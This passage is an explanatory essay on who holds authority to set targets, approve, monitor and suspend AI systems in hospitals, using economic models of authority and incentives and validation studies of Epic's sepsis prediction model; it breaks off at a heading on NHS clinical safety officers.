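# Who holds authority to approve, monitor and suspend AI systems in safety-critical organisations

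## The decisions to be made and the people who make them

A safety-critical organisation is one whose failures can directly cause death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Examples include hospitals, airlines, vehicle operators and chemical plants, many of which now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the work where such failures occur. Somebody in the organisation has to decide what each AI system should achieve, whether it may enter service, who monitors it and when to withdraw it. A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision and have others carry it out. Organisations distribute these rights partly by design and partly by accident, and the result can affect how long a faulty system keeps running.

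A hospital, for example, buys an alert that uses vital signs and laboratory results to predict which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate. The company that sells and updates the alert is the supplier, and the hospital, which uses it in its own operations, is the deployer. The alert works well for a year. Then the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment and starts admitting older patients, and the model, which was trained on different data, begins to miss patients who are deteriorating. Nurses notice that the alert did not go off for a patient who collapsed, but they assume that the IT department tracks such failures. The IT department keeps the software running and considers its accuracy a medical matter. The medical director, who signed the approval, assumes that the supplier would warn her if the product had gone wrong. The supplier considers what happens on the wards to be the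 hospital's responsibility, and everyone involved believes that somebody else can switch the alert off.

The case is invented, but most of its parts resemble what people have described in real interviews. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 clinicians, informaticists, computer scientists and legal experts who work on hospital AI. One informaticist said that nurses rarely see a pattern because one notices a failure with one patient, a colleague notices another months later, and both assume it was a one-off. A computer scientist said that IT departments are too busy "keeping the lights on" to recalibrate models. Another doubted that looking after a deployed model was a machine-learning researcher's role, and could think of no existing post that suited the job. A legal expert compared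 relying on the physician as the last check to taking every player on a soccer team except the goalkeeper off the field.

Nearly everyone interviewed knew that models lose accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. Owens and colleagues therefore attribute the vacuum to incentives rather than ignorance of the risk. Hospitals, they argue, fear being "left behind" and are not always liable for harms they never knew about, so an institution can gain from not looking for them. The liability argument is an interpretation, and the sample is small and drawn from people with ties to academic research. The study shows how the vacuum arises, but not how many hospitals have one.

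Much of the writing on hospital AI is about who answers for harm rather than who can act to prevent it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review, separates legal liability, the treating clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty of oversight and the supplier's duties of accuracy and updating, and finds them all under-specified. The uncertainty extends beyond the United States. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) describes clinicians who could not tell whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for an injury. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some participants wanted developers, hospitals and clinicians to share accountability, while others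 worried that patients would then not know who was responsible for their care.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose that accountability should follow operational control, so physicians would answer for the judgment in each case, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limits. This seems right, but applying it requires knowing who controls what, which an organisation chart does not reliably show.

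### Formal and real authority

The medical director in the example has a title, a signature and the right to withdraw the alert, but it is less clear whether she controls what happens to it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A rule, contract or job description can confer formal authority, while real authority depends mostly on who has the information.

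Their model has a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would pick blindly. The subordinate puts in effort and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*. The superior, at a cost in time, learns the same with probability *E*. If she is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If she is not and he is, he recommends the one *he* likes best, perhaps because it helps his career or is less work, and she accepts it. She does so because his favourite, though worth less to her than her own, is still worth something on average: a fraction α of the value *B* that her own favourite would bring. Her expected payoff is therefore

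*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − the cost of her effort.

The factor (1 − *E*) × *e* is the probability that the subordinate has real authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical director has time to study one proposal in five and that the project manager has mastered his subject nine times in ten. His choice then goes through in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, although she could lawfully reverse every one. Even a diligent and confident director would sign in these cases, because signing is the best choice given what she knows.

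Several ordinary conditions push control further down the hierarchy. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. When a decision is urgent she investigates briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she does not investigate at all. A bonus tied to results leads the subordinate to prepare more proposals and makes the superior feel less need to check them. In the model the bonus rewards what the superior wants, but a hospital bonus for patient throughput may reduce her checking just as much without measuring safety at all. Having several superiors can also weaken control, because if they share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave it to the others. Aghion and Tirole note that having more people check can outweigh this when a little checking takes little effort and a lot takes a great deal, so adding superiors can either weaken or strengthen control. The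 hospital with the silent alert looks a lot like the case where each superior leaves the checking to the others.

The superior should not necessarily check everything. As *E* rises, she overrules the subordinate more often, so he gains less from investigating and does less of it. If their aims differ enough, he is also better off withholding information that would make her own enquiries easier. Giving the medical director every formal power could therefore leave her knowing less about the alert.

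The rubber-stamping result depends on the assumption that the superior prefers the subordinate's favourite option to doing nothing. This assumption often fails in safety work, where a manager's favourite alert might be worse than no alert. Aghion and Tirole deal with this possibility in a footnote. If one of the serious candidates would leave the superior worse off, even an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence she can verify that rules that candidate out. So a director who cannot judge a model herself can still require results from her own wards before she signs. A salesman's assurance does not help her, because she cannot check it.

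The 1997 paper does not test this theory on data, but it suggests how an organisation might find out where real authority lies. One could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A simpler way is to look at whom staff try to win over.

### Six decisions about one system

Within the deployer, the business owner is the manager who answers for the output, cost or revenue of the activity that uses the AI. For the alert, this could be the head of inpatient services, who has to free beds for new patients. The safety function consists of the deployer's staff whose job is to judge and limit risk, such as a patient-safety officer.

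Proposals for dividing the work between them are similar. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends a named clinical owner for each system and an oversight body that approves its intended use, monitoring measures, incident-reporting route and update procedure. The supplier provides documentation and new versions, but the hospital decides whether to authorise them. Pan and colleagues also want a multidisciplinary committee to approve each deployment. Others prefer a single officer. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, describes a chief health AI officer who vets models, monitors their performance and phases out those that perform badly. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings, an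 engineer at George Mason University, argued that any organisation whose AI could cause harm should have a chief AI officer.

The table shows a typical distribution of authority, based mainly on hospitals, but practice is uneven and individual organisations will differ from it. There is little direct evidence on pay and promotion, so the last column is based largely on what each post is normally responsible for.

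| Decision | Who usually decides | What that person knows | What the organisation rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets: what the system must achieve, and which errors are tolerable | The business owner, often starting from the supplier's default settings | Workload, staffing and cost; much less about which patients the model misses | Output and cost |
| Pilot approval: whether to try the system in real operations | A committee or senior executive, on papers from the project team | What the papers contain | Visible innovation; Owens and colleagues heard often about the fear of being "left behind" |
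| Monitoring: what to measure in service, and how often | A clinical owner or data team on paper; in practice, whoever finds the time | Average performance; seldom the single failures that nurses see | New projects and working software, rarely the discovery of a decline |
| Suspension: whether to take the system out of use | The business owner or the executive above | The cost of stopping, at once; the harm, only through other people's reports | Continuity, delivery and revenue |
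| Incident reporting: whether an event goes on record and who hears of it | The worker who saw it, then the line manager | One event in detail, without the others like it | A clean record, in some workplaces |
| Supplier review: whether to accept the product, its updates and its tests | Purchasing and IT staff, sometimes with the oversight body | The supplier's own documentation | Price, delivery and compatibility |

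The entry on clean records comes from Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, who warned at the same workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents. This can happen without anyone intending to conceal them. In a viewpoint article, Pan and colleagues make the related recommendation that hospitals should not judge AI by throughput alone. They propose measuring how often staff carry out required checks and how often they appropriately decline the system's advice. They acknowledge having no prospective evidence on patient outcomes or on whether the scheme can work in a busy clinic.

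The table also complicates Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the informed person ends up in control. The nurses know more than anyone about the alert's failures, yet they control almost nothing. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described a similar case to the National Academies, in which data scientists who worked closely with users had little standing in their team and gave way on methods they thought important. The difference is probably that the model's subordinate turns knowledge into a proposal, which the superior has when she decides, while a nurse who saw one silent alert has no proposal to make. The nurses' knowledge stays divided among them, and the project team writes the document that the director receives. Real authority therefore goes to whoever assembles the information into a document that a superior can sign.

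### Advising, vetoing and deciding

Including the safety function in decisions may therefore change little, depending on the authority it has. An adviser has a right to be heard, someone with a veto can block what others propose, and a decision-maker can choose a course of action and order others to follow it.

A veto offers less protection once a system is running, because it applies only to proposals. A patient-safety officer with a veto over launches can stop an alert from being introduced on the wards. But if an alert is introduced and begins to miss patients six months later, there is no proposal to veto. The alert stays in use by default, and removing it requires a decision that the officer may have no authority to make.

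Joseph Wallace, a director of data and AI governance at the software company Adobe, thinks that most companies have given their governance staff only the right to advise. His 2026 article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, lists the model registers, risk classifications, dashboards and councils that firms have built in recent years. The chief AI ethics officers and responsible-AI teams who run them can flag a problem, recommend a remedy and escalate, but they generally cannot stop the system. According to Wallace, that power usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. He would ask any company who has the authority to stop a model, whether that person knows it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it upsets a colleague's plans. The invented hospital fails on the second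 question because its medical director has the authority but does not realise that everyone is waiting for her.

Wallace writes as a practitioner and gives no counts. He speaks of "most companies" from a post inside one of them, and he builds such programmes for a living (Adobe's own has a reporting line separate from the product teams). Software firms also differ from hospitals, where a doctor can at least disregard a bad alert even if nobody withdraws it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives his claim some outside support. It codes roughly 1,400 reported AI incidents and finds that, where nothing stopped the system, the more common failure was a missing technical or legal capacity to stop it. Nobody has measured how many safety functions have only an advisory role.

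MIT Sloan, in a 2026 article on what it calls minimum viable governance, warns that too much control creates bottlenecks and drives staff to workarounds, including unauthorised AI tools. Aghion and Tirole's result about initiative also supports this objection to giving people more power to say no. The objection applies most to prior approval, which makes every project wait for a signature, and less to a right to stop a running system, which delays no one until somebody uses it.

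Aghion and Tirole analyse this kind of arrangement as contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without asking, and the superior may intervene afterwards, but reversing a project that has already started imposes a loss, *c*, on her. She will intervene only when letting the project run would lose her more. The arrangement keeps much of the subordinate's initiative and still catches the worst cases, but how well it works depends on the size of *c*. A hospital whose nurses have given up their own routine for spotting deteriorating patients has made *c* large, so its medical director will have reason to put up with a worse alert for longer, even if she is well informed and has full authority to act.

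## Setting performance targets and alarm thresholds

Before a ward uses the deterioration alert, somebody has to decide how many deteriorating patients it must catch and how many needless calls nurses will tolerate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers usually set such targets for flight controls and similar systems. They identify how the system could cause harm in its surroundings, write safety requirements that include an acceptable failure rate, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. Verifying that the finished product meets the requirements is a separate, later step.

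By their account, no modern aircraft has had an accident because that verification failed, and the failures came from the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the designers had not properly dealt with the likelihood and danger of a fault in a single sensor. A product can therefore meet its target and still kill people because the target was wrong.

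Hospitals seldom set targets this carefully. The supplier's default setting affects safety, and so does any patient throughput target the business owner is working to. Somebody may have chosen that target without considering the alert.

### Measured and unmeasured work

A throughput target can reduce safety without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how, using a model of an employer and a worker who has more than one task. The employer cannot observe effort, only measures of its results, which contain random error. Some tasks have no measure at all. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to each measured result, and the worker weighs it against the effort and the risk of losing money by bad luck. The model also assumes that a worker on a fixed wage will willingly work a certain number of hours and, having no reason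 to prefer one task, will divide them as the employer asks.

Suppose that the head of inpatient services willingly spends ten hours a week on two tasks, discharging patients to free beds and following up patients whom the alert missed. The hospital counts the discharges, but nobody counts the follow-ups because the alert leaves no record when it fails to fire. Both tasks matter, so let the value to the hospital be the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. On a fixed salary, she follows the hospital's request to spend five hours on each, which is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Then the hospital adds a bonus for discharges. The two tasks are equally tiring, but only discharges now earn her extra pay. She moves all her time to discharges and, because of the bonus, works twelve hours instead of ten, so the value to the hospital falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

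Even a small bonus has this effect if the hours are fully interchangeable. Flat pay is then the better contract, even if the worker does not mind risk. Economists had usually explained weak bonuses by the cost of making workers bear risk, but in this model the bonus does harm by increasing effort on the measured task, as intended.

The example is extreme, because it makes the discharges worthless when nobody follows up the misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for less extreme cases, in which extra work on one task displaces only some of the other. In simplified notation,

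best bonus rate = (*V* − *d* × *U*) ÷ (1 + *R*).

*V* is the value of one more hour of measured work, *U* is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. *R* grows with the error in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. If an hour on discharges is worth £100, an hour on follow-up is worth £300, and each extra hour on discharges displaces half an hour of follow-up, the top line is 100 − 150 = −50. The hospital would like to pay her to discharge fewer patients, but she could do that without any effort, so it does best to pay no bonus, even if it counts discharges perfectly. If follow-up is worth only £120 an hour, the top line is 100 − 60 = 40. A bonus is then worthwhile, but less than half the size the hospital would choose if it looked at discharges alone.

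*d* can also have the opposite sign. If preparing a discharge involves reading the patient's chart, and reading charts makes missed deterioration easier to spot, rewarding discharges increases both kinds of work, and the bonus should be larger. An output target therefore does not always harm safety, but whoever sets one needs to know which unmeasured work competes with the measured work for staff time.

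The argument for flat pay is weak because it relies on willing effort. If nobody follows up missed patients without being paid to do it, a fixed salary will not change that. The 1991 paper also contains no evidence about accidents. Its evidence comes from electronics sales forces and from fast food, where franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the value of the restaurant itself. Their example of factory workers on piece rates, who may produce more but take poorer care of shared machines, is closer to safety.

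Pressure of this kind can arise without a bonus scheme. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described an AI-based surgical training system that recorded students' mistakes. The students were so afraid of the record that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. A promotion that depends on throughput could redirect a manager's attention much as a cash bonus could.

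AI can also make an unchanged target harder to meet. Cristina Banks told the same workshop about a call centre that automated its low-intensity calls to become more efficient. Workers lost the breaks those calls had provided, handled one demanding call after another, and became more stressed and anxious. Banks did not say whether the company had a quota, but if it had kept one based on the old mix of calls, the same number per hour would have meant considerably more work. A hospital that keeps its old targets after software takes over its simplest cases would have the same problem, and staff would be likely to make up the time by cutting back on tasks that nobody counts.

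Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies. An employer can measure quality as well as quantity, as many factories that pay piece rates do. It can restrict the activities that compete with a neglected task instead of rewarding that task. Or it can divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. Their result on dividing work is a good argument for a safety team whose pay does not depend on output. But it assumes that the tasks can go to different people, and whoever sets an alarm threshold affects both output and safety with a single number.

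### The threshold of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). Raising this threshold reduces the number of alerts but may miss more patients with sepsis.

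Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. The following table is based on their published totals, with some cells calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
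|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (33 per cent). Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had about seven false alarms for every correct one. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because clinicians had already acted. Only 183 of the 843 patients detected had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

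An alarm threshold implies a judgment about how many needless checks one detected patient is worth. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher who worked on the study and headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, described the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. If finding a septic patient is worth *b* needless checks, then checking a patient whose probability of sepsis is *p* is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than 1 − *p*. At a threshold of 6 per cent, the two sides are equal when *b* = 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16, so a hospital that chooses this threshold is in effect deciding that finding one septic patient is worth about 16 needless checks.

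In practice, the hospital may not know what level of risk its alarm threshold represents. Later studies found that the first version's scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 6 did not reliably correspond to a 6 per cent risk. The second version's scores are not probabilities.

If Michigan had raised the threshold, the results might have been 3,000 stays with an alert, 500 of them involving sepsis (these figures are invented). The share of correct alerts would have risen from 12 to 17 per cent, which would look like an improvement in a report. There would have been 3,628 fewer false alarms but 343 more missed cases, or between 10 and 11 needless checks avoided for each additional patient missed. The change should be welcomed by someone who would accept at most 8 needless checks to detect one more patient, but opposed by someone who would accept up to 16.

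The nurses would gain most directly. MedCity News quoted a concern that frequent sepsis warnings caused them "moral distress", because each one made them wonder whether they were failing a patient. Other patients on the ward would get some of the nurses' time. At ten minutes a check, the business owner would gain about 600 hours of work, which would show up in the staffing figures. Some of the 343 patients would be worse off, but no record would show this, because nobody is notified when an alert is not sent. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, because the burden of false alarms is measured but missed patients are not.

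How much these patients would lose depends on how quickly staff recognise sepsis without the alert. If the proportion treated late were the same as among the patients detected at Michigan, about 74 of the 343 would have received antibiotics late. The hospital would then avoid roughly 49 needless checks for each patient who could have benefited from the alert. A higher threshold may be reasonable on a ward where experienced nurses recognise sepsis quickly, but it is more dangerous where staff have come to rely on the alert.

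Epic disputed the Michigan findings. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said the study had used a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would not have caught any of the 1,709 cases the system missed, and could have missed others. The article also reports that, in a sample of 11,500 patients, Epic's system was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alert that makes many errors can still save lives, but the association could also reflect other changes in care.

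The two sides also counted different cases as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that adopts a supplier's accuracy figure is therefore also accepting the supplier's definition of the disease.

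### The same threshold in different hospitals

The Michigan results concern the first version of the product. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and can be trained further on data from a hospital's own patients. By Epic's count, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

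*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version in two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The threshold was again 6, which the paper reports Epic had recommended. This weakens the company's reply that Michigan's threshold was low, although a threshold recommended for emergency departments may not suit inpatient wards. Alerts appeared in 5 per cent of the 145,885 visits, compared with 18 per cent of the stays at Michigan. If an alert counts as correct when sepsis occurred within six hours of it, the model detected 14.7 per cent of cases, and 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

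Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found the new one more accurate at every site and every threshold. The threshold needed to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia. Michigan would detect fewer than 60 per cent of its cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's. A hospital group that sets one threshold for all its sites for consistency may therefore be giving patients at different sites very different protection.

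Even the 60 per cent leaves out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count, because the model cannot give a reliable score that early without one. At Michigan they made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, and counting them as undetected reduces the share detected from 60 per cent to about 42. Changing the alarm threshold would not help these patients, but faster blood tests might.

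*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained copy of the second version, which ran at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, without clinicians seeing the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model detected 82.4 per cent of cases under the definition most common in research, and 11.4 per cent of its alerts were correct. There were 5,832 cases among 198,494 encounters under that definition, but only 2,366 under one modelled on the definition used in US hospital quality reporting. A manager who answers for the quality report may therefore have a case count less than half that of the clinicians.

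How alerts are counted matters just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area group, without local training. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point. When they counted each hospital stay once, the model detected 62 per cent of cases and gave 6 false alerts for each true one. When they assessed its predictions hour by hour, it gave 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse would experience. An executive who approves a threshold based on the first figure may not anticipate staff complaints about false alerts.

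| Study | Model and place | Threshold | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Version 1, Michigan | 6 | 33% | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024 | Version 1, Houston emergency departments | 6 | 14.7% within six hours | 7.6% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, four health systems | 14 to 37 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
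| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 82.4% | 11.4% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, Tufts | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the patients, the periods counted and the local training differ. None of the studies measured whether patients lived longer because of the alert. In all of them, most alerts were false, including those from the better version.

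Hospitals often respond by muting an alert for several hours after it first goes off. Wong and colleagues recommended this in 2026, after calculating that an eight-hour pause would substantially reduce the number of alerts at all four sites. Tuttle and colleagues also modelled an eight-hour pause, but found that the model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis fell to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the pause then silences the alert as sepsis approaches.

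The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the volume of alerts and the other their accuracy. The Tufts result comes from a preprint about one hospital group and a model without local training, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, the length of a pause is a safety setting, like the threshold. An IT department that can change it to deal with complaints has real authority over how many patients the hospital misses.

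### Who should choose

Clinicians have a strong claim to set the threshold because they know what a false alarm interrupts and what a missed case looks like. They may accept many false alarms in return for a high rate of detection. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older alert at Intermountain Medical Center in Utah, for which clinicians set the goals of detecting 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flagging fewer than 15 patients a day. The emergency department had 352 sepsis cases in 15 months, so an alert performing at those limits would have raised about 24 false alarms for each case it found.

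Other clinicians have their own interests and might have chosen differently. A nurse on an understaffed shift has to deal with every false alarm, while a physician who fears blame for a missed case may want an alarm for almost every patient. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that researchers evaluate different thresholds for nurses and physicians. A lower threshold for nurses makes sense if they can do a quick first check, but it also gives them the larger share of the false alarms.

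Managers can argue that the right threshold depends on resources that only they control. A hospital that added a nurse to each shift could respond to more alarms and safely set a lower threshold, but without the extra nurse, a low threshold may produce alarms that nobody has time to answer. One objection to letting the business owner decide is that her figures include the cost of checking alarms but not the patients missed.

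The safety function is not responsible for output, so it is the natural judge of how many missed cases are tolerable. But if it is accountable only for missed cases, it has its own bias. A safety officer who does not have to check on patients when an alarm sounds might set the threshold so low that ward staff learn to ignore the alarms. At the National Academies workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society observed that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. This applies to safety officers as well as chief executives.

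Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion that each task should be the responsibility of one person is a reason not to give the threshold to a committee of all three. Their point about restrictions suggests a better arrangement. The safety function could set the minimum share of cases the system must detect, measured on the hospital's own patients with an agreed definition of sepsis. The nurses could set the maximum number of false alarms they can answer in a shift. One named clinician would then choose a score that meets both limits, and the business owner could ask for different limits but not change the score. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement against the alternatives, so the case for it is based on reasoning about incentives.

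It would at least show when no score satisfies both limits, a problem that a single number can hide. Intermountain's goals allowed false alarms for about 7 per cent of patients without sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold of 9 produced them for 19 per cent. The researchers had picked 9 because it gave the best balance between detection and false alarms, so any score high enough to reduce false alarms to 7 per cent would have detected fewer than 80 per cent of cases. The patients at the two places differ, so this is only an illustration. But a hospital with those limits and that model would have to find more nurses to answer the alarms or leave the alert switched off, and the clinician who chooses the score cannot hire staff.

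## Approving a pilot and its expansion into routine use

Once a hospital has decided how many patients the deterioration alert may miss and how many false alarms its nurses can answer, someone still has to approve its use on a ward. Approval is usually for a pilot first, a trial in real operations that is limited in scale and time. If the pilot goes well, the hospital should then decide whether to make the alert part of routine care, a decision that is easy to overlook because the alert is already running.

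### From proposal to routine use

The table sets out a full approval sequence. It combines published recommendations with the practice of several hospitals, which often merge or skip steps.

| Step | Who should sign | On what evidence | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The business owner or a clinical sponsor | A stated problem and a measure of success | The hospital carries on as before |
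| Risk classification | Someone outside the project, such as a patient-safety officer | The harm an error could cause, and how soon staff would notice it | The project waits, or goes ahead on its own team's label |
| Local test | The head of the team that ran the test | Results on the hospital's own patients, with the alert hidden from staff | The project waits, or relies on the supplier's figures |
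| Limited trial | The clinical owner and the safety function | The local test, a staffing plan and a fallback (a way to do the work without the alert) | The alert stays off |
| Decision to expand | An executive or committee answerable for every ward affected | The trial's results, including the patients it missed | The trial continues and may spread |
| Routine use | A named clinical owner, for a fixed term | Results from monitoring | The alert stays on |

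Once a pilot is running, the alert stays on if nobody makes a decision, so the approval needs an end date on which the alert is switched off unless somebody signs again.

Proposals do not necessarily come from the wards with the greatest need. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of Rush, a Chicago health system, told a panel covered by Becker's Hospital Review that the people who brought ideas had a passion for the subject or a "very persistent" vendor. One protection is to fix the measure of success before anyone evaluates the tool, as South Shore Health in Massachusetts now requires. *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, also in Becker's, suggests that the measure for a system that predicts deterioration might be a change in transfers to intensive care. If the project team could choose afterwards among ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of improving by luck, it would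 have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "success".

For the local test, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, recommend running a model silently on current patients before staff see its output. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way. Hussein and colleagues report that most US hospitals use predictive models, but that only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. A limited trial is then needed to learn whether nurses respond to the alerts, which a silent test cannot show because staff do not see them.

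Participants in a short trial may overestimate how much it shows about safety. Say the alert runs for a month on 300 patients and seriously harms none of them. If the true probability of such harm is *p* for each patient, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The trial therefore cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the alert seriously harms about one patient in a hundred, which would be 300 people a year in a hospital that used it for 30,000 patients annually. In general, if *n* patients have no event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Whoever approves the expansion should expect to discover rare harms only afterwards, and should keep the trial's supervision in place until wider use has had time to reveal them.

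### Who decides in four American health systems

Hospital groups disagree about how much of this sequence one body should control. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta encourages its clinical specialties and other departments to set up their own AI governance. Nabile Safdar, its chief AI officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that specialists know what they need and the organisation should trust them, provided it gives them triggers for escalating a case. These include AI that deals with patients autonomously, software that takes actions by itself, conflicts of interest and unauthorised use of AI.

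A deterioration alert might set off none of these four triggers. It only notifies a nurse, and the specialty that wants it may have no financial interest in it, yet patients can die if it fails. Emory may have other triggers that would apply to it, but a hospital that copied only these four would leave the decision with the department that asked for the alert.

TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes an assurance laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York that tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before deployment, then makes a recommendation to the governance team. The people who approve a tool therefore have evidence from outside the project, which Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior lacks. At Inova Health in Virginia, by contrast, the leader who sponsored a tool previously also completed its ethics assessment.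 Mount Sinai's laboratory only advises, so counting how often the governance team approves a tool against its recommendation would show how much real authority the laboratory has.

Independent testing also takes a lot of work. For each tool, staff may have to map the clinical workflow, design and run an evaluation, and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai, which has more than 100 AI uses live, is trying out software from Signal 1 to shorten the work, although Robbie Freeman, its chief digital transformation officer, says the hospital cannot yet automate the whole process.

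In about a year, Montefiore, a ten-hospital group in New York, has twice decided to change how it approves AI systems. It began with a small body that could decide quickly, but clinical staff and those concerned with financial return then reached different conclusions, and their disagreement became a bottleneck. The second version brought everyone together in one large group. Sudipto Srivastava, the chief data and analytics officer, told the panel at which Gautney spoke that a large structure suits deliberation but not speed, so Montefiore is designing a third version with risk tiers. Low-risk proposals will be approved with little or no scrutiny, medium-risk ones will get a lighter review, and only the most complex or expensive will need full strategic input. However, cost is a poor guide to danger, because an alert that comes with the hospital's record system may cost little to switch on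 and still put patients at risk.

Emory, Mount Sinai and Montefiore have different committees, but at all three the scrutiny a system receives depends on how someone classifies it at the start. That person can have more influence over the outcome than the committee members, who may never see the case.

Central control seems to be common. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 64 leaders in a federally funded network of US medical research institutions how they decide whether to adopt generative AI. Of the 36 who completed the survey, 22 (61.1 per cent) described a centralised, top-down approach. The survey is small and already dated. Fifteen of the 36 answered for a research centre without its hospital, and three-quarters of the institutions were still experimenting. The survey also doesn't cover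 predictive alerts. But its findings on who takes part in decisions fit the invented hospital well. Senior leaders were involved at 94.4 per cent of the institutions, while nurses were involved significantly less often than researchers or IT staff.

### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

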